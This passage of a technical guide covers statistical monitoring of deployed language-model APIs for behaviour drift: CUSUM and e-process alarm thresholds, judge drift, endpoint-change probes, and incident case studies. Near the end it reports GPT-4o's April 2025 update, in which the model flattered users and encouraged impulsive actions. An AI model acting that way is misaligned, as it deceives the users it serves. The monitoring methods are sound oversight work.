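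When compliance is rare, this guarantee is far below the actual average number of answers before a false alarm. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds calculated exact average run lengths for detecting a rise in rate from 1% to 2.5%. Their threshold, equivalent to 4.9 on the scale used here, guarantees only about 130 answers, but the exact average was 29,249. For rates of 2% and 4%, a standard approximation gives an average run length near $200\,e^h$ if the answers are independent.

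| Threshold | Guaranteed average run length | Estimated average run length | Delay after a doubling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.6 | 100 answers | 80 days | 2.4 days |
| 6.2 | 490 answers (2 days) | 410 days | 3.3 days |
| 9.2 | 10,000 answers (42 days) | 23 years | 4.8 days |
| 11.5 | 100,000 answers (417 days) | 230 years | 6.0 days |
| 13.8 | 1 million answers (11 years) | 2,300 years | 7.3 days |

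Each extra day of delay makes false alarms about seven times rarer. An evaluator who wants about one false alarm a year could use a threshold of 6.2 instead of 11.5 and detect a doubling in about half the time.

Checking the sum only once a day gives nearly the same threshold with a firm guarantee. The day's 240 answers then count as one observation, so the average run length is at least $e^h$ days, and a threshold of 6.0 guarantees an average of at least 417 days. Detecting a doubling takes three to four days.

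Evaluators can also set the threshold by simulation. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a function that finds the threshold that gives a chosen probability of a false alarm over a set period, such as 5% in one year. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* gives tables for baseline rates from 0.1% to 4%, which are also useful for designing the version described here.

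### What an ignored cycle does

The average increment at a true rate *p* is $0.714\,p - 0.0206$, which is positive whenever *p* is above 2.89%. Suppose the rate averages 2% but rises to 3% every afternoon and falls to 1% every night. In the afternoon, the sum rises by an average of 0.0008 per answer even though the daily pattern has not changed. An evaluator who sampled only in the afternoon, with a threshold of 11.5, would get a false alarm about every 26 days.

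Sampling around the clock removes most of the harm. When the rate is 1%, the sum falls by 0.0135 per answer, which more than cancels the afternoon's rise. The overall frequency of false alarms changes by only a few percent, although they cluster toward the end of the busy hours. A slow cycle is more dangerous than a daily one because it keeps the rate high for longer. Losing quiet-hour slots to failed requests also increases the danger.

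*Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* shows that the effect of ignoring an influence can be hard to predict. In simulations of charts designed for an average run length of 400, leaving out known risk factors reduced the average to between 267 and 296 in one scenario and raised it to more than 430 in another.

Banerjee, Gurram and Whipps (2019), in *Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Detecting Changes in Statistically Periodic Random Processes*, solve the problem with Periodic-CUSUM, which gives each slot of the cycle its own before-and-after distributions. If $f_n$ is the distribution expected in the slot of observation *n* before the change and $g_n$ the one expected afterward, the recursion becomes

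$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1}) + \ln\frac{g_n(X_n)}{f_n(X_n)} .$$

The evaluator takes the usual rate for each hour from the fitted cycle. In an hour when that rate is 3%, the monitor now tests for a rise to 6%. A compliant answer still adds 0.693, but any other answer subtracts 0.0314 instead of 0.0206, so the average increment without a change is −0.0097. In an hour with a usual rate of 1%, it is −0.0031. The sum therefore falls on average at every hour until something changes.

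A threshold of ln β guarantees an average run length of at least β observations. The detection delay is about ln β / *I*, where *I* is the average increment over one full cycle after the change. Banerjee and colleagues prove that no other method has an appreciably shorter worst-case delay when β is large. For a doubling at every hour of the cycle, *I* is almost the same as without the cycle, so the delay is still about six days at a threshold of 11.5.

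The proof assumes independent observations, a known period, and known distributions before and after the change. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the usual rate is 2.75% in the busy half of the day and 1.25% in the quiet half, and only the busy-hour rate doubles. A monitor designed for a doubling at all hours would take 13.5 days to detect it, because the unchanged quiet hours keep lowering the sum.

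To watch for *M* possible changes, the evaluator can run *M* sums side by side and raise each threshold to ln(β*M*). Adding a second sum for a busy-hours-only doubling raises the threshold from 11.5 to 12.2 and cuts that delay to 9.2 days. In *Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution*, Oleyaeimotlagh, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) handle an unknown set of affected slots similarly, by averaging the evidence over the possibilities. When the size of the change is unknown, they design the monitor for the possible change that is hardest to detect.

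Prompts can also have separate baselines, as patients do in surgical monitoring. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) found that false alarms depend considerably on the mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. If the compliance rate of the panel's 24 risky prompts doubles from 20% to 40%, a sum with separate baselines detects the change in 4.6 days instead of six. The stable prompts need a small assumed baseline, such as 0.1%, because the formula divides by $p_0$.

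### A bound on ever raising a false alarm

A monitor with an average run length of exactly 417 days has about a 58% chance of a false alarm in its first year, because the times to a false alarm are spread widely around their average. An e-process can instead guarantee a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

An e-process works like a gambler's wealth. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the harmful-compliance rate is at most 2%. The wealth doubles after each compliant answer and is multiplied by 0.96/0.98 after any other. If the rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

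$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1 ,$$

so the gambler can't expect to gain. According to Ville's inequality, the chance that such a wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the evaluator looks. For a 5% limit, the alarm goes off at $20. The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM increments, but CUSUM returns to zero after bad luck and the gambler does not.

The bet also works with a daily cycle if the evaluator checks the wealth only after each full day. For independent multipliers whose means have a given average, the expected product is highest when the means are all equal. Differences between hours, or between risky and safe prompts, can therefore only reduce the gambler's expected gain, as long as the average rate over the day's answers is at most 2%. If weekdays are worse than weekends, the average must stay within that limit on weekdays too.

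A single bet loses money while nothing is wrong. After four normal weeks, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth would be near −43, and it would take 24 days of doubled compliance to reach $20. Farran avoids this by splitting the initial dollar among bets that start at different times. If a new bet starts each day and the one for day *d* gets a share of 1/[*d*(*d* + 1)], the shares add up to $1. Detecting a doubling then takes about five days if it happens after four weeks, and eight or nine if it happens after two years, because later bets start with less money.

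*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) sets out both kinds of guarantee. A detector with an average run length of at least *A* can be built so that its chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations is at most *m*/*A*. With daily checks, keeping that chance to at most 5% over a year requires *A* = 365/0.05 = 7,300 days, which gives a threshold of 8.9 and a delay of nearly five days. Limiting the chance of a false alarm forever adds a further delay that grows with the logarithm of the time already spent monitoring.

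An average run length is the more natural target for a monitor that runs for years, since staff will investigate each alarm and then restart the monitor. The stricter guarantee suits a single high-stakes claim, for example that a model no longer behaves as it did when a customer signed a contract.

These methods also work for scores that are not yes-or-no, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 100. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine e-processes that start at different times into detectors with a guaranteed average run length, even when the evaluator doesn't know the scores' distribution. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that, for many such problems, no earlier method had a provable run length.

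### When observations are not independent

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about how observations relate to each other, and they can fail badly on real data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a detector of this family to monitor the errors of forecasting models on five real datasets, including weather and electricity. With α at 5%, at most about seven of the 135 runs should have raised a false alarm, but all 135 raised alarms. CUSUM-style detectors on the same data also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a guaranteed average run length of 100,000.

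The software worked as intended when Han and Qu gave it independent random scores, alarming in at most one of 60 runs. When they fed artificial data without drift through the whole forecasting system, it alarmed in all 60 runs. The system's own errors therefore violated the detector's assumptions, although the test does not show which part of the system was responsible. One source of dependence was that consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 time steps. Some of the alarms on real data may still have been justified, since weather and traffic do change.

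Answers to a safety panel should be much less dependent than overlapping forecasts, because each comes from a new request, but even weak dependence can shorten the average run length. Mousavi and Reynolds found that a correlation of 0.05 between successive outcomes cut their chart's average run length from 29,249 to 18,465. For the 240-prompt panel, a correlation of 0.01 between answers from the same slot would cut the estimated run length at a threshold of 6.2 from 410 days to roughly 100. At a threshold of 11.5, the run length would still be well over ten years, so a cautious threshold also protects against modest dependence.

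Han and Qu recommend publishing any such guarantee alongside the raw number of alarms on clean data, a test of the deployed monitor on data with no change, and measures of dependence. For an API monitor, the evaluator can count the alarms on a self-hosted control whose weights and server do not change. One month without alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, so the evaluator should also simulate many long records with the correlation and cycle estimated from the real series.

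### Errors in the baseline

The monitor needs a value for the normal rate, and a small error in that value can greatly change how often false alarms occur. Four weeks of baseline data give a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. If the evaluator estimates 2.0% but the true rate is 2.3%, the average run length at a threshold of 6.2 falls from 410 days to about 85. If the true rate is 1.7%, the average run length increases to about eight years, but the monitor is slower to detect a rise to 4%.

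In *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013) reach the same conclusion for yes-or-no outcomes in general, and warn that low rates may require an unrealistically large baseline sample. They recommend a Bayes estimator, which combines the data with prior knowledge and still gives a usable value when the baseline contains no events. If that estimate is still too imprecise, they suggest monitoring a continuous measure instead. For a safety panel, this could be the judge's numerical severity rating.

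It isn't enough to choose a threshold that gives the right run length on average over all possible baselines. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, show that choosing the threshold this way makes short run lengths more common, because a few extremely long ones pull up the average. In their example, the actual run length varied substantially even with 1,000 baseline observations. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) likewise notes that early false alarms can become more likely even when the average run length increases.

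Gandy and Kvaløy solve this by resampling the baseline data many times, measuring how much the required threshold varies, and raising the threshold enough that about 90% of monitors set up this way reach the intended run length. The added delay was modest in their simulations. A simpler precaution is to set $p_0$ near the top of its plausible range. With the threshold kept at 6.2, using 2.3% instead of 2.0% means that a rise to 4% takes 4.9 days to detect instead of 3.3.

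### Slow trends

A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling is poor at detecting a small or gradual rise. Its sum does not tend to increase until the rate passes 2.89%, so a rate that rose slowly from 2% to 2.8% over a year could go undetected for a long time. If the rate settled at 2.5%, the monitor would take about 38 days on average to alarm with a threshold of 6.2, and about 14 months with a threshold of 11.5.

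A second sum designed for a rise to 2.5% would shorten the wait to about three weeks, at the same false-alarm rate as the first sum with a threshold of 6.2. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* suggests running several charts for different sizes and directions of change when no single change is the obvious target. Running extra sums requires higher thresholds to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

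Updating the baseline can hide a trend. If the rate rises by 0.1 points a week and the evaluator resets $p_0$ every Monday, the measured difference never exceeds about 0.1 points, yet after 20 weeks the rate has doubled. Farran's method, which compares each observation with all earlier ones, has a milder form of this problem. As observations from after the change join the reference group, new ones stop looking unusual, so the monitor has to detect the change before then. Evaluators should keep the original baseline fixed and compare against it every few months, even if they adjust the cycle more often.

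### Several metrics and models

False alarms add up across monitors. An evaluator who tracks four metrics on each of five models has 20 monitors. If each monitor raises a false alarm every 410 days on average, the evaluator will get one about every three weeks.

Banerjee and colleagues raise each threshold by ln *M* for *M* independent streams, the same correction as for *M* possible changes. For 20 monitors the increase is 3.0, which raises the threshold from 6.2 to 9.2 and the delay from 3.3 to 4.8 days. The added delay is small because evidence accumulates exponentially. An evaluator can also divide a limit on the total chance of a false alarm unequally, for example by giving half of it to harmful compliance and splitting the rest among the less urgent metrics.

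Watching a metric for both rises and falls counts as running two monitors. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) ran two cumulative sums on newborns' health scores, one designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score and the other a halving. Li's e-process similarly divided its 10% false-alarm limit among five scoring criteria and two directions, which raised each alarm threshold from 10 to 100.

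### Choosing a threshold from its costs

A CUSUM will eventually detect a lasting doubling, so the cost of a threshold that is too high is mainly the harm done during the delay. Let *F* be the cost of investigating a false alarm, *D* the daily cost of an undetected doubling, and *Y* the average number of days between real changes. With the estimated run lengths for independent answers, the average cost per day is about

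$$\frac{F}{0.84\,e^h} + \frac{D}{Y}\times\frac{h}{1.9} ,$$

where the first term is the cost of false alarms and the second the cost of delay. The total is smallest at

$$h = \ln\!\left(\frac{2.3\,YF}{D}\right).$$

Suppose a real change happens once a year. If a false alarm is a tenth as bad as one day of undetected doubling, the best threshold is 4.4, which gives a false alarm about every two months. If a false alarm is as bad as ten such days, the best threshold is 9.0. A false alarm is 100 times worse in the second case, but the detection delay only doubles, from 2.3 to 4.7 days, so a rough estimate of the relative harm is good enough.

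Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues describe a related approach that minimizes the expected delay plus a penalty for false alarms. Manufacturers call the general method economic design, and *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) applies it to a CUSUM, using a simple approximation for the run lengths. The hard part for a safety monitor is choosing a value for *D*, which depends on how many people use the model and how dangerous the requests are. It may be far higher for instructions on making weapons than for copyright violations.

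### A sensitive first alarm and a fresh sample

A single threshold has to be high if every alarm triggers a disruptive response. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses such as human review, switching to a fallback, and suspending a feature. Han and Qu's forecasting system responded to alarms automatically, and at one point this made its error about 12 times larger than if it had ignored them. It is safer for the first alarm to trigger only more sampling.

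For the 240-prompt panel, the evaluator could set the first threshold at 4.6, which detects a doubling in 2.4 days. After an alarm, the program runs every prompt seven more times over the next 24 hours, at 70 prompts per hour. The check must use only these 1,680 new answers, because the monitor stopped at a high point and including the earlier answers would bias the result toward confirmation.

If the normal rate for that day is 2%, the evaluator confirms the change when the new rate is above 3.1%. This cutoff allows for a correlation of 0.01 within slots and for the uncertainty of a four-week baseline. About 1% of false first alarms would be confirmed, as would about 90% of real doublings of the rate. If a real change is not confirmed, the first monitor will usually alarm again within a few days.

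If answers are independent, false first alarms occur about every 80 days and confirmed false alarms about every 22 years. Detecting and testing a doubling takes about 3.4 days, compared with 4.8 days for a single CUSUM with a similar false-alarm rate. The confirming samples add about 9% to the regular number of answers. If answers within a slot have a correlation of 0.01, false first alarms occur about once a month, confirmed false alarms occur about every eight years, and the confirming samples add about 25%.

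A fault that lasts only an afternoon may end before the fresh sample begins, so an unconfirmed alarm may still have been real. The evaluator should therefore keep the original answers and error logs. If several unconfirmed alarms occur at the same time of day or on the same weekday, the monitor's estimate of the cycle is probably wrong.

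## Finding the cause of an alarm

A confirmed alarm means the score has changed, but the model may be the same. The judge, the evaluator's own program and the serving stack can each change the score, and it is best to check them in that order. The first two checks take little work and rely mostly on stored data. They also must come first because every test of the serving stack uses the same judge and program. An outsider can rule out many causes this way, but can seldom tell new weights from a new hidden prompt without the provider's help.

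### The judge

For the judge described earlier, which flags 2% of safe answers, doubling the true rate of harmful compliance raises the measured rate from 3.96% to 5.92%. The measured rate would rise by the same amount if the model stayed the same and the judge started flagging 4% of safe answers, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which change happened.

An anchor set can show whether the judge has changed. It is a fixed set of stored answers with trusted labels, usually from people. Because the answers stay the same, the judge must have changed if it starts scoring them differently. In this example, the anchor set needs many safe answers because the judge now wrongly flags more of them. With 500 safe answers, the judge would flag about ten before the change and 20 after it. If an unchanged judge relabels 1% of answers at random, the number flagged typically moves by only about two.

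Li turned this idea into a continuous monitor. After every fifth new item, the current judge also rescores one of 200 anchors, picked at random. If the anchor's human label is *h* and the judge's current score is *y*, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor records

$$\tilde g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2} .$$

One e-process measures evidence that the average of $\tilde g$ has moved from its starting value, and another measures evidence that the scores of new items have fallen. If the anchor alarm comes before the new-item alarm, or within a set number of items after it (the guard window), Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge. Otherwise, the rule attributes it to the system under test.

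Li tested the rule on an assistant's answers and on summaries, which people had already rated. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The first test used a real version change in the judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rule detected the change in all 60 runs on the assistant's answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, and it never identified the system as the cause. Li acknowledges that this last result was partly guaranteed, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a more lenient judge doesn't lower scores.

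A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the scores and could set off the main monitor. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 29 of 120 runs on the assistant's answers and 5 of 120 on the summaries. Widening the window to 300 items cut these errors to 10 and 0. Using too few anchors caused far more errors. When Li used 50 anchors, rescored one every 20 items, and simulated a harsh change in the judge, the rule made the same mistake in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant's answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries, because the main monitor alarmed about 300 items before the anchors did. An evaluator who is already investigating an alarm can avoid this delay by rescoring the whole anchor set at once.

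Li's rule has other limits. If the judge and the system both change, it reports only the judge's change. It pools all topics, so it could miss a judge that has become stricter only about weapons. The human labels go out of date if the evaluator's definition of harm changes.

Rescoring stored answers deals with the first limit. The evaluator has the current judge score the answers from the weeks before and after the alarm, mixed together in random order. If the gap in scores between the two weeks disappears, a change in the judge caused it. If some of the gap remains, the answers changed. This check needs no human labels, but the evaluator needs the anchors to tell whether the old or the new version of the judge is more accurate.

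The right response to a changed judge depends on how it changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, and a simple correction could remove most of that shift. The new Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction worked, and an evaluator would have to rescore the old answers. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one, so it is useless for judging proposals.

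Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 judge calls to tell these cases apart. One of their warning signs is that more than half of the items get the same score. That sign doesn't suit rare behavior, since even a perfect judge would label 98% of the answers to the 240-prompt panel as safe. For harmful compliance, the anchor set should include enough harmful answers to check that the judge still separates them from safe ones.

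Anchors give a rough estimate of the size of a shift. Gemma's average shift was 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors but 0.11 on a larger set of proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the anchors underestimated the shift, with 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger set. Mistral's collapse did not occur when the two versions scored code reviews. Anchors should therefore come from the monitor's own panel, and the evaluator should correct the series by rescoring it instead of subtracting the shift measured on the anchors.

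The judge may still be wrong about new answers even if the anchors are steady. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges that do well on standard harmful prompts can fail on answers to adversarial attacks, sometimes doing little better than chance. Someone should therefore read the answers the judge has flagged since the alarm, along with a sample of those it passed.

### The evaluator's own program

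The next step is to compare the stored requests from before and after the alarm, character by character. They should differ only in ways the evaluator intended. A new version of a software library may have changed a default setting, or a bug in the rotation may have sent some prompts twice and left others out. If the requests differ in unintended ways, the evaluator can run the old version of the program alongside the new one for a day. If only the new version gives the unusual score, the model is not the cause.

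The program can also break without anyone editing it. Chauvin and colleagues found that on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent to its GPT-4.1 models through the gateway OpenRouter if they asked for fewer than 16 tokens of output. A test that asked for a one-word answer would have started to fail within the hour. The effect on the score depends on how the program treats failures. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters, counts every empty response as a refusal to capture blocking by the API. Under that rule, empty responses caused by an overloaded server would make the model look more cautious.

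The evaluator can test the rest of the program by running it on stored raw responses from before the alarm. The program should reproduce the old results exactly, apart from random variation in the judge's labels. If a self-hosted control's score also changed at the time of the alarm and the judge is steady, the fault is probably in the program or the prompts.

### The serving stack

If the judge and program are sound, the served answers have changed. The first check is whether they changed at all hours. If the average harmful-compliance rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, it may be 4% all day, or 6% in the busy half of the day and still 2% in the quiet half.

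To tell these apart, the evaluator can run the whole panel five times in about two days, in the order busy, quiet, busy, quiet, busy. Comparing each quiet run with the average of the busy runs on either side of it cancels a steady trend. If the true rates are 6% and 2%, the evaluator will detect the difference about 94% of the time from these 1,200 answers, provided they are independent. Before interpreting the result, the evaluator should subtract any busy-hour difference that existed before the alarm. A remaining difference suggests that load is the cause, for example through filters that time out or a fallback model. If the adjusted rates are equal, a lasting change such as new weights, a new filter or a new hidden prompt is more likely.

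Capability questions narrow the search further. A weaker fallback model or a crude low-precision copy would probably do worse on mathematics as well as on safety, whereas a new safety filter should not affect mathematics scores. However, a small set of questions can reveal only a large loss of capability. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 67% with 80% power takes roughly 3,800 answers before the change and as many after it, so finding no change in a few hundred answers is weak evidence that capability stayed the same.

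For open-weight models, the evaluator can run the same weights locally, which excludes any filter that the provider adds, or send the panel to another host. Hosts may differ even when nothing has changed, so the comparison should be between their changes over time:

$$(\text{API after} - \text{API before}) - (\text{control after} - \text{control before}) .$$

This only works if the control was already running before the alarm. It is also noisier than looking at the API alone. With a week of answers in each of the four groups, a rise from 2% to 4% at the API gives an expected z-score of 2.6, compared with 3.4 for the API alone.

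Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a system that makes such comparisons automatically in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers into vectors, and tests whether their distribution has changed from a baseline. In trials on their own server, the system immediately detected a different model, a new version, different serving software, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. It took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

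The system also compared commercial hosts of the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, it detected no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but almost every round at the host DeepInfra looked like a new change. Leshin and colleagues point out that a host may spread requests over different machines, which makes it hard to distinguish a change from constant instability. An alarm from such an endpoint is therefore weak evidence of when any particular update happened. The causes of changes detected from outside are rarely confirmed, but when the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, in December, the company confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

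Evaluators can't run closed models on their own computers, but several are available through more than one cloud platform. If the score moves on one platform but not on another, the first platform's stack is the likely cause. If it moves on both, the cause may be new weights or a filter that both platforms use.

Latency is a useful clue because it is easy to record. The evaluator should use the time until the first token arrives and the number of tokens per second after that, the two measures Li and colleagues used to compare hosts. Total response time is misleading because refusals are usually shorter than full answers, so a model that refuses more will seem faster. If speed and score jumped on the same day, the provider may have changed its hardware or routing. Steady speed doesn't rule out a new filter or new weights of the same size.

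### Log-probability tracking

Two cheap methods can show whether an endpoint changed around the time of the alarm. The first tracks log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities that the API returns for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Because these vary slightly from request to request, the method averages them over two groups of requests and calculates

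$$S = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right| ,$$

where *V* is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the two groups. To judge whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the analyst shuffles the requests between the groups many times and recalculates it.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. For the live survey of 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues had no confirmed changes to calibrate against, so they set a much stricter rule. They flagged a change between adjacent 24-hour windows only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Small updates like those in the laboratory tests would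 probably not have met this rule.

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, and 34 of them involved open-weight models. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which were tracked for a combined 6.9 years. If changes occur independently across endpoints, this is consistent with any true rate up to about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year. One of these OpenAI endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, tracked from June to December 2025, which covers all of Tschisgale and Wulff's physics series. A large, lasting change to that snapshot during their study is therefore unlikely.

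Comparing adjacent 24-hour windows reveals almost nothing about whether the snapshot had a daily cycle, because the cycle affects both windows equally and cancels out. To look for a cycle in the same data, the analyst can compare busy hours with quiet hours across many days. If the cycle is a sine wave, the averages of its high and low halves differ by 1.27 times the amplitude. Shuffling the "busy" and "quiet" labels within each day shows how large a difference chance would produce.

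### Border-input tracking

Many APIs don't return log-probabilities. Border-input tracking, or B3IT, needs only the first token of each answer. It uses border inputs, the near-ties described earlier. If the model's raw scores for the two leading tokens differ by *d*, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature *T* is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}} .$$

With an exact tie, each token appears half the time. Suppose an update moves *d* from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%, so a few samples are enough. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, which makes ties more common. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

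Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, or an average of 52 cents on the cheaper endpoints in the live test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 of these for 23 days, sending each up to five inputs once a day and collecting three answers per input. They counted a change when the answers stayed close to the original mix for at least four days and then stayed far from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this criterion. The changelog of the host Together AI confirmed one of the changes, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had begun going to a different one with 14 billion. Chauvin and colleagues could offer only a possible explanation for another two.

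Eight changes in 23 days is a much higher rate than in the log-probability survey, but the endpoint samples and rules differ too much for a direct comparison. The live test also queried each endpoint every 24 hours, so it could not have detected a regular daily cycle. With queries at varied hours, border inputs might be the most sensitive way to find a cycle caused by rounding, since rounding matters at near-ties.

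Both methods detect changes in an endpoint's outputs, but they do not show whether the model became more or less safe. A new graphics chip can trigger the same alarm as a new set of weights. In the log-probability survey, one flagged change at the host Chutes altered only the text of the tokens and not their probabilities, which suggests a trivial change in how the software decodes them. Methods that examine longer answers, such as the comparison of word use and tone in *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), have the same limit.

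The opposite error, in which the probes miss a real change, matters more for safety. A separate filter that blocks dangerous requests would not normally react to the letter "x", so a provider could weaken it greatly without affecting the results of either method. AI Watchman recorded a jump in GPT-4.1's refusals in late August 2025, when log-probability tracking flagged nothing at OpenAI. A separate filter may have changed, or the change may have been too small to meet the strict rule. Evaluators should therefore use these probes to date a change, but should never dismiss a safety alarm because the probes found nothing.

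### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits, and reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed on April 20.

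Only the first two changes overlapped, and none was active between April 10 and 16. The score therefore changed in abrupt steps. Anthropic hasn't published the size of each effect on users, so the scores below are invented. They are based on a normal score of 70 and losses of two, one and three points.

| Dates | Active changes | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Until March 3 | None | 70 |
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort | 68 |
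| March 26 to April 6 | Lower effort and lost reasoning | 67 |
| April 7 to 9 | Lost reasoning | 69 |
| April 10 to 15 | None | 70 |
| April 16 to 19 | Short answers | 67 |
| From April 20 | None | 70 |

Averaged by calendar week from March 2, these scores are 68.6, 68.0, 68.0, 67.4, 67.0, 69.1, 68.3 and 70.0. They look like a slow decline followed by an uneven recovery, although every change was sudden. Daily scores would show the steps but would be noisier. Different users also saw different series. Someone who always started new sessions never encountered the bug, and someone who set the effort level manually avoided the first change. Anthropic says that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

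The third change shows how easily a monitor can miss a short fault. Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks without seeing a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them. A monitor with 240 questions a day would have collected 960 answers in the four days before the reversal. If the drop was from 70% to 67%, the monitor would have had only an even chance of detecting it, even with a perfectly known baseline and the right dates.

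Anthropic says that the API was unaffected. An outside evaluator could have checked this by running the same tests through both Claude Code and the API. If scores had fallen only in Claude Code, a change in the model's weights could not have been the cause. The evaluator would have needed to set the reasoning effort explicitly in the API, because Claude Code's default was one of the things that changed.

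### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", so the shift was in honesty more than in refusals. According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

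Measured sycophancy in ChatGPT would have risen for up to two days, stayed high over the weekend, dropped partway on Sunday night, and returned to normal by Tuesday. With only one or two weeks of data, an analyst could easily have mistaken this for a weekend cycle. Data from the weekends before and after would have shown whether the pattern repeated.

The update was fully in place and uncorrected only on Saturday and Sunday. An honesty panel of 240 answers a day would have produced 480 answers over those two days, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points for a rate near 50%. It could reliably have detected a shift of six or seven points. A panel that measured only refusals or harmful compliance might have shown no change. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, though some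 expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

OpenAI believes that several training changes combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An outsider could not have worked this out from the answers, because a system prompt can change the same behavior that new weights caused, as the partial fix on Sunday night did. The update applied to ChatGPT, so an evaluator who tested a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API should have seen no step in the results.

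### From evidence to cause

The evaluator should also check the provider's changelog and status page, though a notice may give a date without a cause. For example, on October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a possible problem with three API services and at first said only that the company was investigating. Such a notice is evidence of a serving fault if the score fell at the same hour and recovered when the incident ended. A notice from the same week is much weaker evidence, because a provider may publish several in a week.

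The table lists the most likely cause of each pattern and what an outsider still can't tell.

| Evidence | Most likely cause | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The judge scores the anchors differently, and the gap between weeks disappears when the current judge rescores both | The judge changed | Whether its provider changed the weights or something else |
| Anchors are steady, but a self-hosted control moved too | The evaluator's program or prompts | Usually nothing, once the evaluator replays old requests |
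| Empty or failed responses rose, and the score on usable answers is steady | An outage, a new API rule or a filter that blocks requests | Which one, if the API gives no reason |
| The score worsened only at busy hours | Load, acting through filter time-outs, a fallback model or a lower-precision copy | Which one, unless the responses carry filter errors or the name of another model |
| Safety and capability both fell at all hours, and endpoint probes changed | Different weights, a lower-precision copy or a new hidden prompt | Which one |
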